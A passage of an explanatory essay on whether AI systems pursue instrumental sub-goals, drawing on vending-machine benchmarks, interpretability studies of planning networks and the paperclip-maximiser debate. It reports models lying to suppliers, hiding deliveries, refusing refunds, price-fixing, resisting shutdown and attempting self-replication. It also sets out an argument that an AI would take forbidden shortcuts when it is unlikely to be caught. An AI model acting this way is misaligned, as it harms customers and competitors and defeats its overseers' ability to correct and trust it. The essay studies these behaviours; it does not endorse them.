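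The designers had asked for some of this by telling the model in its prompt to reason before answering, though they didn't tell it to reason at length or check for mistakes. Pretraining had also largely removed the problem of sparse reward before reinforcement learning began, because the model already got some answers right. If every AIME problem were equally hard for it, a model with a 15.6 per cent success rate would get at least one right answer in 16 attempts about 93 per cent of the time. The clip maker that guesses ten steps at random would have about one chance in 65,000 of succeeding in as many attempts.

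The habit of checking probably also existed before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a test of the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 mathematics questions. Some of its answers already included "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but answers with more of this reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites attempts to reproduce R1-Zero in which the habit was present at the start of training.

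In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many models. They looked at 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 finished models still hardly ever wrote "wait". One model wrote it 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, and other phrases for second thoughts didn't replace it.

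In OLMo-3, whose developers have released every stage of training, the use of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during a middle stage that included examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to nearly 13. The count is an imperfect measure of checking, because a model can revise its answer without writing "wait". But these results suggest that reward mostly strengthened a habit the models had picked up from text, and that models can get much better at mathematics without visibly checking their work.

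R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Its rewards didn't cover readability, so the company collected thousands of examples of more natural reasoning to train its successor, R1.

### Told to make money

Most current language models could list what a small shop needs, such as stock, prices and a way to take payment. Pursuing these sub-goals without a reminder is harder than naming them when asked, and continuing to pursue them for months is harder still. The AI safety company Andon Labs tests these harder abilities by putting models in charge of vending machines.

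In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. The prompt makes its bank balance at the end the only measure of success. The agent can search for suppliers, email them, order goods, move them into the machine and keep notes. The machine costs $2 a day, so an agent that just waited for money to arrive, as Kruel's traveller waited for the continents to move, would run out after 250 days.

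The instruction isn't quite a bare goal, because it also states a sub-goal, which is to stock popular products from wholesalers. It leaves the agent to find the wholesalers, judge their prices, bargain with them and line up replacements in case they go out of business. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

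In one run of the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not get its goods into the vending machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges. All the models had some runs that went off course like this, and running out of memory did not explain the failures.

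Newer models do much better. The figures below are averages over five or six runs, and the descriptions come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Balance after a year | Conduct towards suppliers, customers and rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six games against rivals |
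| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate deliveries; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected price-fixing about thirty times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35, less than it started with. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best score in the table.

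The models lied without being told to. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose, so these weren't just memory lapses.

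The lie about soda was a way to get cheaper stock, but it was not necessary, because GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that was more honest than its predecessors and earned less. The models differ in many other ways, so honesty may not be why it earned less.

A model's general knowledge can also interfere with a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details of its sales formula from the published paper. It spent the year suspecting that failed suppliers and unhappy customers were part of the exam, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since the designers do include dishonest suppliers. The report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the low score, but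 it shows that a model may have learned about a test from its training text, in addition to the business the test imitates.

### A real shop

In 2025, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they nicknamed Claudius, a small shop to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its main instruction in *Project Vend*, which was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius chose what to sell and set the prices, while people did the physical work.

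Claudius was good at finding suppliers. It found two sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk, and it started taking advance orders after an employee suggested it. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also once claimed that it would deliver products in person.

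Claudius could name a sub-goal without keeping to it. An employee asked whether it made sense to give Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers. If so, Claudius also had an aim learned in training, which conflicted with its instruction to make a profit. Such aims make it harder to predict an agent's sub-goals from its instructions alone.

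Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Weeks that lost money largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure, checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The team also added a second agent as chief executive, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

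The agents still needed people to step in. They were about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price when a staff member told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over a version of the shop, it bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had found that none of the company's real-world agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

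The checking procedure supports designing in some of the steps, and so does a newer test. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents run a network of vending machines in which every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock. People wrote those rules for one narrow job, and the rules could not find a new supplier or answer a complaint. But restocking on time earns money in this business, and a model that can explain that routine well may still do it badly over a long period.

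### Do they seek what would help with any goal?

The vending agents mostly pursued specific means, such as cheaper soda, but other researchers have looked for the general ones Bostrom described. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and co-authors, uses written scenarios in which a model has a task and an opportunity to do something like copy itself or avoid shutdown. Another language model judges whether the response pursues one of these convergent sub-goals. In one case, a model told to make money tried to replicate itself. Models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, pursued convergent sub-goals more often than those trained mainly on human preferences.

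That fits Salib and Goldstein's warning, although the two groups of models differed in ability as well as training. The scenarios also make the opportunity obvious, and a written answer has no consequences for the model, so the test is closer to asking a model to name a convergent sub-goal than to watching it pursue one.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects whether a model pursues convergent sub-goals. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), Jakub Hoscilowicz used the same scenarios but added a short passage to each that either encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. One version of the Qwen3 model pursued convergent sub-goals in about 82 per cent of scenarios with the encouraging passage and about 3 per cent with the discouraging one. The 82 per cent result mainly shows that the model follows instructions. The 3 per cent result is more informative,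 because a sub-goal that followed inevitably from having a goal should be harder to remove with a sentence or two.

Researchers have a similar dispute about shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, in a few cases even after being told to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the models had two conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow the shutdown. When they added that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes resisted despite explicit instructions not to interfere, and that the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often they resisted.

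Ambiguity is a good explanation for much of this, and it is compatible with Omohundro's. If a model takes finishing the problems as its goal, then staying on is a means to it, just as locking the door against the technician was for the clip maker. Making the priority clear changes the goal and removes the reason to stay on. The experiments give little sign that models wish to survive regardless of the task.

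Some of the vending agents sought power over their rivals without being prompted to, although telling an agent that only its bank balance counts gives it a fairly direct reason to do so. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a plan by Claude Fable 5 to supply a competitor with stock so that it could control his prices. In other simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These deals don't always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

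During 2025 and 2026, companies also disclosed real incidents in which agents working on an assigned task took harmful steps that nobody had authorised.

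## Evidence of sub-goals inside trained networks

Watching a system take the right steps in the right order doesn't show that it is aiming at them. One participant in the forum debate over Omohundro's paper gave the example of bees, which store honey without knowing that it will get them through the winter. Another replied that bees don't need to know this, because evolution favoured those that stored honey. Both seem right. In an ordinary year, a bee that foresaw the winter would behave just like one that merely had an urge to store honey.

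Training can play the same part as evolution. Suppose an agent fetches wire whenever the spool is empty. It may predict that it can't make clips without wire, or training may have strengthened a habit of going to the storeroom at the sight of an empty spool. If the bending machine breaks down for good, an agent that predicts should stop fetching wire, while an agent acting from habit will probably carry on. Such tests help, but an agent that stops might just have a second habit for broken machines. Researchers have therefore begun to look for plans inside the networks.

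### Reading a plan and changing it

Most of this work uses probes, like the ones that read the colours of the discs from inside Othello-GPT. If *g* is the list of numbers inside a network, a typical probe gives each possible answer *k* a score

score of *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

where *w*ₖ is a list of weights learned from examples, and the answer with the highest score wins. To check that the probe isn't working out the answer by itself, researchers can train another one on the raw input, or on a network that has had no training, and compare the two.

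As with Othello, changing the numbers and watching what happens, known as an intervention, is stronger evidence than a probe, because the network may never use what the probe finds. The clock on a factory wall predicts when the workers will go home, whether or not any of them look at it. Moving its hands forward an hour would show whether they do. The equivalent for a network is to change the internal numbers, for example to

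*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

and let the network continue. If its behaviour changes to match answer *k*, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the network was probably using that information to decide what to do.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well, although they gave it no world model or search procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

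In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a network of this kind. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step there, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

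The routes also changed as the network ran. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much as STRIPS works backwards from its goal. In some puzzles the network started on an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, so the network apparently used the time to improve its plan.

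The interventions used puzzles with a short route and a long one. The researchers altered the numbers so that the probe read "never" along the short route and an arrow pointing into the long one. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the network then solved by the long route, which it would not normally take.

| Change to the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's planned route | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
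| Random change of similar size | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's planned route | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Random change of similar size | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

These impressive figures come from puzzles made for the study. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used difficult puzzles from a standard collection. Its probe for the boxes had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100. F1 combines how many of the probe's predictions are right with how many of the actual pushes it finds, so a probe can't score well just by predicting "never" for every square. The probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

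Their interventions worked less often. Changing the planned direction of a box changed what happened to it in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. The network often did not follow a change that would have left a box stuck. For the player's own route, the average was only 7.1 per cent, though the probe had a respectable F1 score of 72.3, which shows why prediction alone isn't enough evidence.

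Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the network sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo. It loses 0.1 points with every step, but its plan changes 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. They concluded that the network paces to gain time for computing. Gaining time to think would then be a sub-goal that no designer had mentioned. The bee problem applies here too, though, since training could have strengthened the pacing just because it tended to come before a solved puzzle.

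In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping team read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 grids of internal numbers, and 59 of them store future moves. In one grid, for instance, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

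The team could also follow much of the planning in the network's weights:

1. The network marks a few squares of possible path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends each path one square at a time, using weights that encode where a push in each direction would move a box.
3. When a path hits a wall, a negative number spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can form.
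4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Step 2 is part of a world model, which nobody had built in. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model.

The team argue that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that has itself learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. That seems fair, since the network compares possible routes and chooses between them. But its internal goal differs slightly from the one it was trained on. The training reward penalises every step, whereas the stored plan has no penalty for length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a short path connects sooner, and the team used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

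Sokoban therefore provides good evidence that a network can learn to plan without a planning module. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the network received one point for each box it placed on a target and ten for finishing the puzzle, so the designers did supply one kind of milestone. But they gave no reward for going round behind a box or moving one box out of another's way, so the network had to find those sub-goals itself.

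### Looking ahead in chess

An earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program based on AlphaZero's design. Leela normally combines a network with a search, but the paper studied the network alone, which processes a position once and picks a move. It used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version couldn't.

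In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 and wins. If the network anticipates the rook move, its numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the numbers for one square at a time with numbers from a slightly different position. Across all the puzzles, replacing the numbers for the square of White's second move was typically enough to cut a 50 per cent preference for the correct first move to 13 per cent. Replacing those for most other squares had much less effect. A probe trained on the network also identified White's second move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

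Nobody told the network to represent future moves, but it had learned by copying the choices of an earlier program that searched ahead. Its look-ahead is therefore weaker evidence of what a system can work out from a goal than the Sokoban plans are. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions that call for look-ahead and followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies a great deal with the position.

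The network may find a good move but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off which move the same network would choose at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer and the final layer replaced it, often with a quieter move. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the later layers had a general preference for safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to counter this preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way.

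This complicates the dispute over sub-goals, because both sides tend to assume that a system will take a useful step once it has worked it out. A clip-making AI could correctly work out that it should shut the furnace for repairs, yet keep it running because stopping production was nearly always a mistake in training. Its behaviour alone would suggest that it had never thought of the repairs.

### From board games to language models

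The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters and the chess network 109 million, so both are far smaller than the models that ran Andon Labs' vending machines. They are also unusually easy to interpret, because each keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Researchers have no comparable layout for reading the plans of an agent that has to find suppliers and bargain with them.

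The best-known evidence from a language model is a poetry experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, they found activity inside it that represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model was writing the rest of the line to reach the rhyme, even though it produces only one token at a time.

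The interventions make this convincing for that poem. But Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt examined, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to every input. Writing a line of verse is also a very short task. The study shows that a language model can aim at something several words away, but not whether the vending agents kept a plan for the year in their internal numbers or just reread their notes and reacted to them.

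Researchers also have to know what to look for. In Sokoban they could guess that a plan would consist of pushes and steps, because nothing else happens in the game. A researcher who probed a clip-making agent for a plan to "buy wire" might find it and miss another plan to buy up the whole supply of wire. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of network and a second game, but they say nobody yet knows whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

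### Routines learned from watching others

If a network already contains something like sub-goals, using them may make learning easier. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) tests this with networks that predict the next action, as a language model predicts the next token. The training data recorded agents visiting coloured places in a certain order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. It included no rewards and no labels showing which place an agent was heading for.

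A probe could nevertheless read off an agent's current destination from inside the network for the grid. The team then added a second network, which steers the first by changing its internal numbers. At each moment *t*, the second network proposes a new setting *z̃ₜ* and combines it with the old one:

*zₜ* = *βₜz̃ₜ* + (1 − *βₜ*)*zₜ*₋₁

The first network continues what it was doing when *β* is near 0 and switches to something new when *β* is near 1. Without being told when to switch, the second network learned to keep *β* near 0 for long stretches and raise it just as the agent in the recording set off for the next place. Each setting had become a routine such as "go to blue".

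The test tasks required longer sequences in new orders and gave a single reward for completing the whole sequence. The first network alone had about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding at random, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress in a million attempts. The system reached a high success rate when reinforcement learning was applied to the choice of routines instead.

Similar arithmetic applies to the clip maker, which needed about a million attempts to get ten choices in a row right with four options each. If those ten choices fall into three routines, and the agent knows eight routines in all, then choosing routines at random will succeed about once in 8³ = 512 attempts.

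This is a promising answer to sparse reward, and it needs no person to label the sub-goals. But the sub-goals were already present in the behaviour the network had learned to predict, just as the steps to a diamond were present in the Minecraft videos. Kobayashi and colleagues say that an agent trained from scratch would have practically no chance of succeeding at these tasks. They also warn that their tasks were simple and carefully controlled. The method would help a clip maker recombine steps it had seen people take, but might not help it discover smelting.

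### When the means becomes the end

An agent can also keep pursuing a learned sub-goal after it stops being useful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key, but nothing for picking up keys, so keys were useful only for opening chests.

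Opening each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense for the agent to collect every key. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

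Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, whereas this agent scores badly by the designers' own measure. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys because keys turned up more often than opened chests and the two went together in training. They compare this with people, who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for descendants.

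The result with the keys suggests that a clip-making AI might stockpile wire even if its designers didn't reward it for having any. If wire was always scarce in training, the AI could come to value wire for its own sake and keep hoarding it in a factory that had plenty.

This experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether the agent wanted keys or just had a habit of going to them. Langosco and colleagues say that other goals might explain their agents' behaviour, and that they haven't shown that any of the agents plans internally. Either way, an agent that worked out a key's value from the number of chests left would have stopped collecting keys.

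More varied training can help. In another of their games, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The keys-and-chests game required a larger share of varied levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt that game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes. Their agent kept overvaluing keys until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests instead.

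They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose hoarding wire ruins production in 1 per cent of the training factories and does no harm in the rest. The habit then lowers the average score by at most 1 per cent of the maximum, so training that stops within 1 per cent of the best possible score may leave it in place.

Their remedy is to keep choosing training levels in which the agent has high regret, defined as

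regret = best possible score − agent's score

An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so training would show it more of those mazes until it stopped hoarding. In theory, perfect training of this kind rules out goal misgeneralisation within the range of levels available. In practice, the results for keys and chests were mixed. When the program had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results, one version did worse than ordinary training, because the agent had rarely done well in mazes with few chests. When the researchers supplied the true best score, the same version learned to value chests even if very few of the original mazes had spare keys. Training a clip maker this way would require knowing how many clips each factory could have made.

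## If a system can supply the means, can it supply the limits?

A paperclip-making machine that can work out that it needs ore should also be able to work out that its owner doesn't want a war over iron mines. Critics of the paperclip story have used this point to argue that the story contradicts itself. If the machine can't tell what its owner wants, it is too incompetent to win a war. If it can tell and starts the war anyway, its reasoning has a fault that should have ruined its other plans long before it could threaten anybody. Kruel, who doubted that a machine would supply even the means unless someone built in the drive to do so, used a version of this argument.

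### Two versions of the argument

Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), discusses a machine that Gary Marcus had imagined. Its programmers tell it to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore's case against the story goes roughly like this:

1. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have vague edges, its information goes out of date, and it often has to cut a search short.
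2. Nearly everyone tells it that the drip is a terrible mistake, which is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong this time.
3. It carries on regardless, so its design must make it treat its own conclusions as certain. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. The machine therefore knows that it is fallible and acts as if it weren't.
5. A machine that ignores such strong evidence about the drip has probably ignored evidence about many other things, so it could never have become superintelligent.

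In a later discussion, Loosemore gave the example of a gardening robot that concludes it must pick strawberries with a flamethrower, even though it knows what fire does to strawberries and can hear the people in the kitchen objecting. The example is convincing because the plan destroys the strawberries and so fails by the robot's own standard. A war over iron mines is different, because the paperclips made from the iron would still be usable.

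Loosemore blames designs that store their goals as explicit statements and maximise a utility function. He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. No single statement of the goal could then override everything else the system knows. He says people, about seven billion of them, are already systems of this kind. One reader replied that such a system might find no plan that satisfies every constraint, or might weight the constraints wrongly.

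Kruel's version starts from ordinary software, where each generation of programs has been better than the last at understanding what people mean and doing it. He thought it strange to predict a program that would understand people better than any human does, yet do what they mean far worse than any earlier program. Loosemore called such a machine a "dumb superintelligence". Kruel's trend is real, but it comes from programs whose users could see the failures and whose makers had good reason to fix them.

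### The foreman and the genie

In Stuart Armstrong's *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot*, the owner of a paperclip factory casually tells his foreman to improve efficiency while he is away. The foreman plans to take over the country, turn its economy over to paperclips and invade the neighbours for their iron. The owner would conclude that the foreman was an idiot, and therefore not much of a threat. Armstrong argues that the owner couldn't conclude this about an AI with the same plan, because it would probably know exactly what he meant to program but follow the program he actually wrote.

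Some invented probabilities show why the two cases differ. Suppose 95 per cent of foremen understand what "improve efficiency" means. One who understands has a one in a million chance of planning a war anyway, and one who doesn't has a one in a thousand chance. If a foreman does plan a war, the probability that he understood is

(0.95 × 0.000001) / (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001) ≈ 0.02

The plan is strong evidence of stupidity because understanding normally stops people from making such plans. Foremen have wages to lose, and most of them dislike war as much as their employers do. If understanding makes no difference to what an AI does, an AI that understands is as likely to make the plan as one that doesn't. The plan is then no evidence of stupidity, and the figure stays at 95 per cent.

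Bensinger made the same reply using the example of a genie. He pointed out that a genie who ruins a wish might not care what the wisher meant, though people tend to assume it must be stupid, weak or malicious. Superintelligence would guarantee that the genie had a good model of the world, including the wisher, but not that its objective had anything to do with the wisher's intentions.

A reader of Loosemore's essay illustrated this with programmers who define benevolence with a formula called B001, when a better formula, B002, would have captured what they meant. The reader accepted that the machine may well discover the difference, but asked why a program that maximises B001 would switch to B002. Loosemore answered that the reader was only repeating the standard story that his essay had already shown to be incoherent.

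Another participant noticed that the two sides were imagining different machines. Loosemore assumes that everything the system knows affects what it does, while his opponents assume that the goal sits in a separate component. The contradiction he describes doesn't arise in their kind of machine, which can correctly conclude both that its owner would hate a plan and that the plan would make the most clips. Rechecking its reasoning would only make it more confident of both conclusions, and it doesn't need to assume it is infallible to go ahead. Loosemore's argument does apply to machines without a separate goal component, but he hasn't shown that every capable machine must be built that way.

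Some people in the debate suggested simply programming the machine to make paperclips in the way the owner means. Bensinger accepted that this would work if anybody could write that instruction, but argued that the programmers would have to write it into an early version that didn't yet understand the phrase. They couldn't ask the finished superintelligence how to do it, because its goal would already be set by then.

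Loosemore proposed code that makes the machine check with its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea, and worried that a machine aiming to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to ask first wouldn't ask about the rewiring. This is a good answer, since a rule about getting permission isn't the same as a score for having satisfied people. But the machine would presumably also write the plan description it sends for approval, and the programmers would be more likely to approve a description that left out the war.

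### What the clip count corrects

The symmetry argument is probably right that a clever system would learn about its owner's wishes as well as it learns about ore. But these two kinds of facts affect the score differently, and the score determines what training strengthens and what a search selects.

The table compares three faults in a system that is scored on clips alone.

| What the system gets wrong | Effect on the clip count | Does scoring by clips correct it? |
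|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know that clips need ore | No clips | Yes |
| It doesn't know what the owner would object to | None, unless the owner interferes | Only if the owner interferes |
| It knows, but the objection has no effect on its choice | None, or more clips, unless the owner interferes | Only if the owner interferes |

Bensinger similarly argued that it is easy to set up a training process that rewards a machine for being more effective, because its effectiveness can be measured by real-world results, but much harder to set up one that rewards correct answers to ethical dilemmas. He added that intelligence helps with almost any goal, whereas sharing human values helps with very few, so a slightly faulty design is more likely to preserve the intelligence than the values.

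Like trade law, the owner's wishes can become a sub-goal for as long as he can enforce them. If a forbidden shortcut adds *g* clips, and the owner has a probability *p* of finding out and would then stop production at a cost of *L* clips, the expected gain from the shortcut is

*g* − *pL*

With *g* at 20,000 and *L* at a million, the shortcut is worth taking only if *p* is below 2 per cent. A system that was bad at hiding things would therefore behave well, while one that was good at it would take the shortcut, even if both had the same objective. Yudkowsky raised this in a comment on Bensinger's post, where he argued that a machine trained with a reward button might act morally as long as it couldn't outwit the person pressing the button. The designers could learn little from its good behaviour during that period about what it would do later.

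A system can also break a limit without understanding anything. Quanta Magazine described in 2022 how a programmer tried to stop his Roomba vacuum cleaner from bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards. The article says researchers worry that machines cannot discern what people really want. The Roomba couldn't, but understanding its owner better would not have changed its score, because collisions at the back were not penalised.

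The asymmetry comes from the objective, so it disappears if the objective includes the owner's wishes. If the owner subtracted enough points for everything he disliked, the system would avoid those things, but he would have to think of every one and notice when it happened. Could the system use its own understanding to do both for him?

### Must the goal come before the understanding?

Bensinger assumed that programmers write the goal first and the machine comes to understand people later. Bostrom discusses a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI with the final goal of making people happy decides to put electrodes in their brains. The AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", he writes, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it will care what they meant only as far as that helps it reach its goal.

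This passage caused a long argument on LessWrong in 2025, when a writer known there as JDP published the essay *Varieties of Doom*. The essay claimed, against Bostrom, that AIs will probably understand the goals people give them before they become superintelligent, and it cited that same line as proof. Readers were baffled because the line says that the AI will understand.

JDP explained that his point was about when the AI comes to understand its goal. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom points out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so programmers would have to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. They would have to do this before the AI had learned what happiness is. On JDP's reading, the definition would be wrong, and by the time the AI understood happiness, nobody would be able to change its goal. One commenter distinguished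 the AI early in training, which doesn't understand the goal, from the finished superintelligence, which does.

The readers were right that the quotation doesn't support the claim JDP attached to it. But the argument he ended up with is good, and it applies to Bensinger as well as Bostrom. With language models, pretraining comes before any training in how to behave. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly observes that current systems have to learn what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early. A model can therefore understand the phrase "in the way that I mean" before anyone tries to give it a goal.

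A system can have a concept and still not aim at it. Another commenter objected that nobody can find the exact concept of human values inside a network and tell the training process to optimise it. JDP didn't claim that this would happen by itself, but he thought the problem had gone from one nobody knew how to solve even in principle to one that was merely tricky.

Even a good model of the owner could fail if the system considered enough plans. A commenter on Armstrong's post had proposed an AI that learns its owner's psychology and rejects any plan he would refuse. Armstrong replied that a clever lawyer could keep to the wording of such a rule and still get a completely different result. Suppose the model wrongly approves one in 10,000 of the plans the owner would hate. A system that considers 100 such plans has a 99 per cent chance of finding none that gets through, but one that considers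 a million will find about 100. If plans that ignore his wishes also tend to make more clips, the best-scoring approved plan will probably be one he would hate.

*Varieties of Doom* makes the same point about combining a well-meaning language model with a deep search. The further the search goes, the more it exploits accidental features of the goal's representation, until this outweighs the model's good intentions. JDP concluded that designers need to measure how much search their representation of the goal can withstand, and make the system stop before that point. He knew of no plausible published plan for doing so.

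### What an instruction in words leaves out

Most people who use AI today type a request instead of writing a formula for *U*. One commenter on Armstrong's post listed what a person leaves unsaid when asking a helper to "get some chocolate". The helper shouldn't spend a fortune, kill anyone or break any laws except the ones everybody breaks, and might tactfully mention the person's diet. The commenter thought the whole problem was getting all this into code. A modern language model would probably follow most of the list without that code, because its training text contains many examples of people buying things in the ordinary way.

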